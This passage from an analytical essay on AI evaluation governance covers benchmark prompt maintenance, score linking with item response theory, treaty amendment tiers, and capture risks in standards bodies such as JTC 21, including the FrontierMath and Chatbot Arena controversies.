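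Formal deadlines don't guarantee that a standard is amended quickly. In an October 2025 paper, CECE (2025), which represents makers of construction equipment, complained that a CEN working group could not make progress on an amendment meant to resolve safety problems in the EN 474 series for earth-moving machinery. CECE blamed revised procedures and the assessment of drafts by outside consultants. The working group had asked for the paper, so it gives only one side of the dispute. The case is still relevant to AI because the consultants check whether drafts comply with EU law, and amendments to harmonised AI standards will face a similar check.

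### Letting measurements replace prompts

A body can also approve a rule for making changes and leave each change to the steward. MLCommons plans to do this for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chat systems, and is building the first parts of this process during 2026. It will replace prompts based on measurements, not on a fixed schedule. A prompt may be replaced if it no longer distinguishes between systems, if nearly all systems handle it safely, or if its results closely follow those of other prompts. Prompts held in reserve can take its place.

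After each replacement, the system will recalculate how well the prompts cover the 12 hazard categories, how difficult they are and how varied their language is. Any gap will become a specification for new prompts. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and how they wrote it, and why it was included.

Delegation makes sense here because no working group could debate 24,000 prompts one by one. But replacing stale prompts can change a result even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system gives 30 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, or 3%. The steward removes 400 prompts that every system answers safely and adds 400 that this system answers unsafely 5% of the time. The system now gives about 50 unsafe answers, or 5%. If the limit is fixed at 4%, this routine maintenance changes the system's result from a pass to a fail.

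AILuminate's relative grades would partly correct for this, because harder prompts should also raise the reference model's unsafe rate. The fixed limit for the top grade wouldn't adjust.

MLCommons also plans to send a prompt's answers to qualified human reviewers when AI judges can't score them with confidence. This is probably an improvement, since such prompts often test the hardest boundaries between safe and unsafe answers. But it seems larger than maintenance because it replaces the scorer for those prompts, which would look like a change of meaning in the Evaluation Cards scheme.

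MLCommons has promised to publish its selection criteria, but the plan doesn't name who will approve the values that trigger a replacement. The working group could approve those values and cap the share of prompts that the steward may replace in one round, for example at 10%. Anything beyond the cap would go back to the group.

### Putting old and new scores on one scale

To measure its prompts, MLCommons is drawing on item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the SAT. A common version of the theory has two parameters for each test item:

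P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In a safety test, P is the probability that a system answers a particular prompt safely, and θ (theta) is the system's level of safety. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the safety level at which a system has a 50% chance of answering safely. The prompt's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as θ passes b. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

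A prompt with a = 1.5 and b = 0 separates a system with θ = 1 from one with θ = −1 well, because the first answers it safely 82% of the time and the second only 18%. If b were −4, both would answer safely at least 98% of the time and the prompt would be too easy to be useful. If b were 0 but a only 0.2, the rates would be 55% and 45%, and the prompt would help little in telling which system was safer.

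The formula doesn't fix a zero point or a unit for θ. Testers often set zero at the average of the systems they tested, so a score of 0.5 on a new version can mean something different from 0.5 on the old one. Testers can convert scores between versions by using prompts that appear in both. The numbers below are invented.

| Shared prompt | Difficulty in old version | Difficulty in new version | Difficulty in new version after a leak |
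|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Without a leak, the prompts are 1.2 apart on the old scale and 1.0 apart on the new one, so the conversion multiplies new values by 1.2, then adds 0.8 to line the prompts up. Prompt B, for instance, becomes 1.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 = 0.2. A new system that scores 0.5 on the new version has a level of 1.4 on the old scale, so it is safer than an older system that scored 1.0 on the old version, even though 0.5 is the lower number.

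If developers have trained their systems on the shared prompts, the systems handle those prompts better than unfamiliar ones, and each prompt looks easier by 0.5. To line the prompts up with the old version, the tester then has to add 1.4 instead of 0.8, so the same system gets 2.0 on the old scale instead of 1.4. The leak makes a whole generation of systems look safer than it is. For an unleaked prompt with a = 1 and b = 1.4, the inflated level predicts a safe answer 65% of the time, while the true rate is 50%.

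If only prompt C had leaked, its difficulty would no longer fit the same conversion as the other two, and the tester could drop it. When all the shared prompts leak equally, they still fit perfectly, and the result looks like real progress. One defence is to run an old open model, saved before the leak, on both versions. Its safety can't have changed, so if its converted score has risen, the conversion is wrong.

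A real conversion needs far more than three shared prompts, because each prompt's difficulty is estimated with some error. A single θ may also be too simple for safety. A system can be good at refusing hate speech and bad at handling self-harm, and then each hazard category needs its own scale and shared prompts. Keeping those prompts secret could become harder because MLCommons plans to invite volunteers from the public and from member organisations to write prompts, and some of those members sell systems that take the test.

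### Making some parts harder to change

Tiered amendment rules let a small group update a protocol's technical details but require much wider agreement to change its purpose. Two draft treaties that would halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, set up these tiers differently. One is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that such AI would lead to human extinction. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, opens with the book's argument.

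| | Treaty on the book's website | *An International Agreement* |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details | Technical secretariat, with a majority vote of the executive council | A faster procedure, with later review |
| Main text | Acceptance by every state party, or a council recommendation that no party rejects within 90 days | Consensus of the executive council |
| Who can block a change to the main text | Any state party | Any council member, initially the United States and China |

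Under the treaty on the book's website, any party may propose an amendment, but at least a third of the parties must support considering it. The amendment can then pass by either of two routes, and a single rejection stops it on both. On the first, every party must accept it. On the second, the executive council recommends it, and parties that haven't replied after 90 days count as consenting. If 57 of 60 parties accept an amendment and three never reply, it fails on the first route and passes on the second.

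If every party has a veto, amendments become harder to pass as membership grows. If each of 100 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a sensible amendment, all 100 would accept only 37% of the time. For two council members, the figure would be 98%. *An International Agreement* keeps the number of parties needed to approve a change small so that the agreement can respond quickly. Other states that join would have to trust the council unless they won a seat on it.

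The technical tier is important in both drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The parties could change these limits after the agreement took effect, and would probably have to, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year, an unchanged limit would allow eight times as much effective computing after three years. The treaty on the book's website schedules a general review only every three years, so it needs a quicker way to adjust its numbers.

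A council could use the same power to weaken a restriction. Raising the upper limit to 10²⁵, for example, would allow training runs ten times as large without changing the stated purpose. The treaty on the book's website requires the full procedure for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of its articles, but the amendment article doesn't specify who decides whether a new definition counts as one. Changes to voting procedures also require the full procedure, so a council majority can't make later amendments easier to pass on its own.

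If an evaluation protocol puts its pass mark in the protected tier, it has to put the definition of an unsafe answer there too. Otherwise a small committee could narrow the definition and cut a hypothetical system's rate of unsafe answers from 20% to 6%, bringing it under the protected 10% limit without amending the limit.

### What happens to old certificates and scores

When a protocol is amended, the adopting body has to decide how to treat systems that passed the old version. Suppose certificates last two years and a stricter version takes effect on 1 January. A developer that passes the old test on 31 December can advertise its certificate for almost two more years, while a rival tested two days later has to meet the stricter rules. Developers that expect to fail the new version will hurry to take the old one. The adopting body can limit this by ending all old certificates on the same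 date, such as 1 July.

Under European law, a standard can be withdrawn at one time and lose its legal effect at another. CEN-CENELEC rules normally give national bodies six months to adopt a new European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones, though the technical board can allow longer for the withdrawal. For harmonised standards, the Commission decides when an old edition stops giving a presumption of conformity. A company could therefore be following an edition that its national standards body has withdrawn but that still gives this presumption, or one that has not been withdrawn but no longer gives it.

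In 2021 the Commission replaced its citation of one version of EN 474-1, the general standard in the earth-moving series, with a newer version and provided no transition period. Manufacturers following the older version immediately lost the presumption of conformity it had given them. The Commission then made an exception and cited the older version again for a limited time so that manufacturers could prepare (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). An AI provider could face the same problem if the Commission switched to a new edition of EN 18286 without a transition period, particularly if an outside assessor had to check the provider's quality system again.

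A transition period is harder to justify when the old test missed a real danger. If a scorer overlooked instructions for making a weapon, keeping certificates in force for six months would leave the public relying on results the tester knows are wrong. The tester could rescore the stored answers within days, suspend the certificates of systems that now fail, and give the others time to take the full new test. Rescoring is possible only if the tester kept the answers, so a protocol should require testers to store them for at least as long as a certificate lasts.

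Old scores need less urgent treatment, but they shouldn't change without notice. Each record under Bousetouane's specification names the release and the exact modules behind it, and anyone reproducing it must use the same software version. A steward can then publish a recalculated score next to the original, with both versions labelled. If the steward overwrites the original, a customer who bought a system because of its 6% unsafe rate may later find 11% on the same page and be unable to tell whether the system got worse or the test changed.

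## How a protocol can be captured, and what limits it

A rule-making process is captured when those its rules are meant to check control it. A steward can follow every rule for amending a test and still serve one group's interests. Capture is hard to prove in AI testing because the companies with the most to gain from a lenient test also employ many of the people who know how to build a good one. An engineer at one of these companies who objects to a scorer may be protecting a product, pointing out a real fault, or both.

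A company can gain control in at least six ways, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Route | How it can tilt a protocol | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | One group fills most of the places | Few others have the skills or time | The body turned away equally qualified outsiders |
| Drafting | A few people choose the wording before anyone votes | Somebody has to write the first text | Drafters reject sound comments more often when outsiders send them |
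| Agenda | The chair decides which proposals get a hearing | Meeting time is short | Proposals that would hurt the same companies keep waiting |
| Funding | A sponsor pays for the test, the staff or the meetings | Good tests are expensive | The sponsor can delay results, or choices move its way after it pays |
| Early access | A developer sees or practises on the test material | The steward has to check that the test works | The developer's system does much better on items it could have seen |
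| Control of data or systems | The developer decides what a tester may examine | Security and trade secrets | Friendly testers get better access than critical ones |

A committee may accept developers' comments more often because their expertise makes the comments better, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove capture. Suppose developers and other groups each send a committee 100 comments, and it accepts 60 from developers and 30 from the others. An outside panel then rates all 200 comments without knowing who wrote them, and finds that every accepted comment was sound. If the panel rates 80 of the developers' comments and 40 of the others' as sound, the committee accepted 75% of the sound comments from each side, and expertise explains the whole gap. If it rates 80 from each side as sound, the committee accepted 75% of the developers' sound comments but only 37.5% of the others', and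 expertise explains none of the gap.

Researchers can only make such a comparison if they can see who proposed what. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, used public records to examine a different subject, an EU law that weakened companies' duties to report on sustainability. It compared lawmakers' meeting records with companies' lobbying positions and found that closed consultations over-represented large companies and those linked to US interests. It refers to capture "risks", and this method can't establish much more than that, because lawmakers may have agreed with the companies before meeting them.

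### When the choice of voters decides the result

A protocol can depend on who votes even if nobody acts in bad faith. In a Delphi survey, experts rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The organisers then recommend whatever reaches a set level of agreement. The result looks like the view of a whole field, so readers can easily overlook who was on the panel.

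Suppose 90% of auditors and 50% of developers want every test report to include failed runs, and the organisers require 75% agreement to add this requirement to the protocol. It would pass with 80% support on a panel of 30 auditors and 10 developers, but fail with 60% if those numbers were reversed. It passes only if auditors make up at least 62.5% of the panel.

Neither panel is obviously the right one, because auditors would write the reports and might charge for the extra work, while developers would have to publish their failures. If the organisers publish each group's answers separately, readers can at least see that the recommendation depends on one group's support. A steward that publishes only the combined 80% hides the disagreement that is most likely to resurface when somebody tries to enforce the protocol.

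### Who sits on JTC 21

The main dispute over who sits on AI standards committees concerns JTC 21, which is drafting the standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates corporate lobbying in the EU, published a study of the committee in January 2025. The committee's list of participants is not public, so the group had to identify them itself and found 143.

According to figures that Corporate Europe Observatory gave the European Commission, more than half of the committee's participants came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society (European Commission, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the participants included four people each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least three from Google. Those four companies therefore had at least 13 participants, about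 as many as all of civil society.

The Commission replied that more than 200 experts had registered, so the study had missed at least 57 people. The study had counted more than half of its 143 experts as corporate, which means at least 72. If the committee had exactly 200 experts and 72 of the 143 were corporate, the true corporate share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the missing people were corporate, to about 65%, if all of them were. But the Commission didn't dispute the main finding that industry supplied most participants, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

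A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture. It cited a spring 2025 survey by JTC 21 of its own participants, which it said showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

| Count | People covered | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 identified | More than half from companies or consultancies | At least 57 people missing |
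| Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 registered | Industry is the majority | No official breakdown |
| JTC 21 survey, spring 2025 | 146 responses | More than half from outside industry | Some people did not respond |

ETUC, the European trade union body that coordinates JTC 21's newsletter on inclusiveness, gives the number of eligible participants as 195, so 49 did not respond. More than half of the 146 respondents means at least 74 people from outside industry. With 74, the share of the committee from outside industry would be 38% if all 49 non-respondents worked for industry and 63% if none did. The two surveys may also categorize people differently. A self-employed consultant whose clients sell AI systems could count as a consultancy in one and as an "independent" in the other.

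A better count still wouldn't show who controls the standards. JTC 21 gives each country one vote, so 13 employees of four companies don't have 13 votes, but they could influence several countries' positions if they joined through different national bodies. The overall count also doesn't show who was in the small group that the standards bodies appointed in October 2025 to finish the most delayed drafts.

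Some of the drafting posts went to people outside the large companies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions. The small firms' chairmanship counts against the idea that a few US companies ran the whole process, but it doesn't amount to public control, because small firms have their own reasons to want cheap and simple requirements.

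Corporate Europe Observatory also asked about a February 2024 meeting of the full committee in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission answered that a national standards body hosts each meeting and picks the venue, and that the next meeting took place at a university in Bath. Free use of a meeting room is weak evidence of influence. It would matter more if Microsoft had also set the agenda or chosen who could attend.

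### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including published affiliations, declared interests, public minutes and a more balanced membership. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

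The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened the inquiry *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* with a letter that asked 13 questions and demanded documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. Anjinho noted that the standards would involve technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this position hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the process.

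The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing the finished standards, but insisted that the technical content was up to the standards bodies. Seven of its officials had registered as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission said its own staff would make the final assessment, although it can hire outside consultants for this.

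The assessment checklist requires tests to be reproducible and wording to leave no room for arbitrary choices. These requirements would catch a standard that limited "unsafe answers" without defining them. They are less likely to catch a clear but lenient definition, because two testers could apply that definition in the same way and both pass a dangerous system. The Commission has to judge separately whether the standard gives enough protection.

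#### Minutes that officials can read but the public can't

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. But it had said in January that the minutes go onto the committee's online platform after every meeting. It also told the Ombudsman that several of its officials can open JTC 21's folders there, so they can apparently read the minutes it wouldn't release.

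The platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so members can't use it to check whether a colleague works for an AI developer. Under a code of conduct, participants also need consent to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. These rules let people speak freely but make conflicts of interest harder to spot, even for committee members.

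CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on a standard, though the public enquiry is open to everyone. They also said they had provided more than usual, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. People can use these channels to follow the subject, but not to find out who proposed a clause or why the committee accepted it.

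To justify confidentiality, the Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the Court's ruling on access to harmonised standards doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that releasing this material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which depend partly on selling standards. The commercial argument is stronger for a nearly finished draft, which people might use instead of buying the standard, than for a list of employers.

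Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, welcoming the detailed reply but saying that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of minutes, agendas and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

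#### The decision of November 2026

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and also made suggestions.

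Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced that it had cleared the Commission and asked it to encourage two private associations to be more open. Neither the Commission nor the associations have to comply. The announcement's headline, about the Commission being asked to enhance transparency, could give the impression that the complainant, Corporate Europe Observatory, had won. The complainant did get many of the Commission's practices onto the public record, which may prove more useful than the Ombudsman's suggestions.

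The Ombudsman's inquiry was also slow compared with the standards it concerned. EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI providers, entered its public enquiry a month after the case opened and gained legal effect six weeks before the decision. Any greater openness will come too late for people who wanted to influence that standard, though most of the other AI Act standards are still unfinished.

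The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research institute, argues that the AI Act effectively hands political decisions to standards bodies, even though the EU system assumes that they make purely technical ones. Better minutes would not answer this objection. The institute suggests that a proposed AI benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Where JTC 21's standards require only procedures and documents, the benchmarking institute might define what counts as a harmful error or set a minimum performance level. It would become a target for lobbying, so it would need its own rules on seats and funding.

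### FrontierMath and the funder's access

A controversy from 2024 and 2025 shows how funding and early access can overlap. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

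OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open, and said it was preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the score did not prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But the arrangement gave outsiders no good way to rule that out.

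A held-out set can help, but a small one detects only a large advantage. Suppose a developer can see 250 problems but not another 50, and its model has an underlying success rate of about 25% on both sets. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two scores (1.96 standard errors). In a harder tier added in 2025, Epoch AI held out 20 of 50 problems. At the same success rate, chance could produce a gap of about 25 points, so a developer could gain a considerable advantage without the comparison revealing it.

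The disclosures that followed helped readers judge FrontierMath scores but did not make the benchmark's funding independent. A developer that pays for a test can also influence it without seeing the answers, for instance by funding a mathematics test when its next model is good at mathematics.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, ranked models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

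Testing several versions and publishing only the highest score raises the published score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that tests one version gets no such increase, although both face the same voters and scoring rule.

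Large developers also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, adding leaderboard data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test used an AI judge instead of the leaderboard's human voters, so the gain on the leaderboard may have been smaller.

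LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test models before release and that a company that chose to submit more models was not treating the others unfairly. This answers the charge of favouritism better than it answers the statistical problem, because an open offer still benefits developers who can afford to build 27 versions. Several of the critics also had a stake, since they worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, but their calculation about picking the best of many scores doesn't depend on who made it.

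Testing before release continued after the dispute. LMArena began as a university project but became a company, raised $100 million in May 2025, and started selling evaluations later that year. It had to earn money from the industry it ranked, so keeping its customers separate from its leaderboard became more important. Publishing the number of private versions beside each score would have helped, as would retesting the winning version on new votes and publishing only the second result.

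### What the remedies close and cost

No single remedy covers all six routes, and some of them make another route easier to use.

| Remedy | Route it mainly closes | Cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced seats | Seats | Pay and training for experts from outside industry | Drafting between meetings |
| Published minutes and affiliations | Drafting and agenda | Less frank discussion; administrative work | Private conversations |
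| Recusal | Votes by members with a direct interest | Loss of expertise | Interests that all members share |
| Independent funding | Funding | Public money or fees | Pressure from the new funder |
| Hidden test sets | Early access | Errors are harder to find; items need replacing | Control by whoever keeps the set |
| Appeals | Errors and bias in drafting or agenda decisions | Delay and legal expense | Decisions that nobody can afford to challenge |

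#### Balanced seats and money to fill them

Reserved seats help only if the organisations holding them can afford to take part. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The Commission's evaluation found that these organisations still struggle with the length of the process and a lack of specialist skills.

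Public funding makes the organisations less dependent on companies but more dependent on the Commission, whose requests and assessments they may need to criticise. Multi-year grants with fixed conditions would reduce the pressure to avoid such criticism. A levy on every developer whose models are tested could also work, if a separate body spends the money and no developer can withhold its share after a bad result.

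A committee that wants a balanced membership must also decide which groups to balance. It could reserve a third of its seats each for developers, auditors and the public, but a consultant who works for developers might claim to belong to any of the three groups. With a third of the votes, the public members could block a proposal on their own only if the rules required more than two thirds in favour. Otherwise, they would need some of the other members to join them.

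#### Published minutes

Openness is probably the easiest remedy for a captured draft, because outsiders can do much of the checking. A standards body could list each expert's employer and main clients, record who proposed each substantive change, and explain why it was accepted or rejected, without publishing every remark. Publishing this when a draft enters public enquiry would give commenters time to use it while still letting experts try out ideas in private.

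Some discussion would then move to private calls and emails before the meeting. The record would still show that a company had proposed a clause that later helped it, and anyone who suspected bias could run the blind comparison of comments described earlier. Without such a record, an honest committee would have little evidence to defend itself against accusations of bias.

#### Recusal

The Commission rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude AI providers. That is a fair objection to a total ban, but not to a rule that would let a developer's employee explain how a scorer works without letting them decide whether to adopt it.

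Even narrow recusal works badly when every member is a developer that would gain from a lenient pass mark, because nobody would be left to vote. MLPerf's balance of competing interests fails then too. A body that decides how strict a test should be needs some members who gain nothing when more systems pass.

#### Hidden tests and appeals

Hiding test items from developers gives the steward more power. A steward could favour a sponsor by choosing items that suit the sponsor's models, and competitors could not see this. An outside auditor could check, but each additional person with access might leak the items. The auditor might therefore see a random sample first, and the full set only if the sample looked wrong.

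An appeal can correct a bad decision that the other safeguards missed, but only if the person harmed can bring one. Developers usually know their scores and have lawyers, whereas a patient who received dangerous advice may never learn that a test existed. If only developers can appeal, appeals will tend to remove requirements that are too strict and leave those that are too lenient. Groups that represent users should therefore be able to appeal on the same terms as developers, with the same access to evidence.

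Appeals also need a deadline and a rule for whether the disputed test applies in the meantime. The Ombudsman's inquiry took 16 months from complaint to decision, which is longer than many AI models stay current. If an appeal suspends a new, stricter test, a company can gain months under the old one by filing a weak complaint, but leaving the new test in force can keep a safe product off the market if the test is mistaken. A short first review, in which the panel suspends only the disputed part and only on clear evidence of error, would limit both problems.

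None of these six remedies gives testers the right to examine a system that its developer wants to keep closed. They can get that right through a contract signed before the developer knows the result, or through a law that requires access. The terms should cover the version that customers use, allow testers to publish unfavourable findings, and apply equally to testers who have criticised the company.
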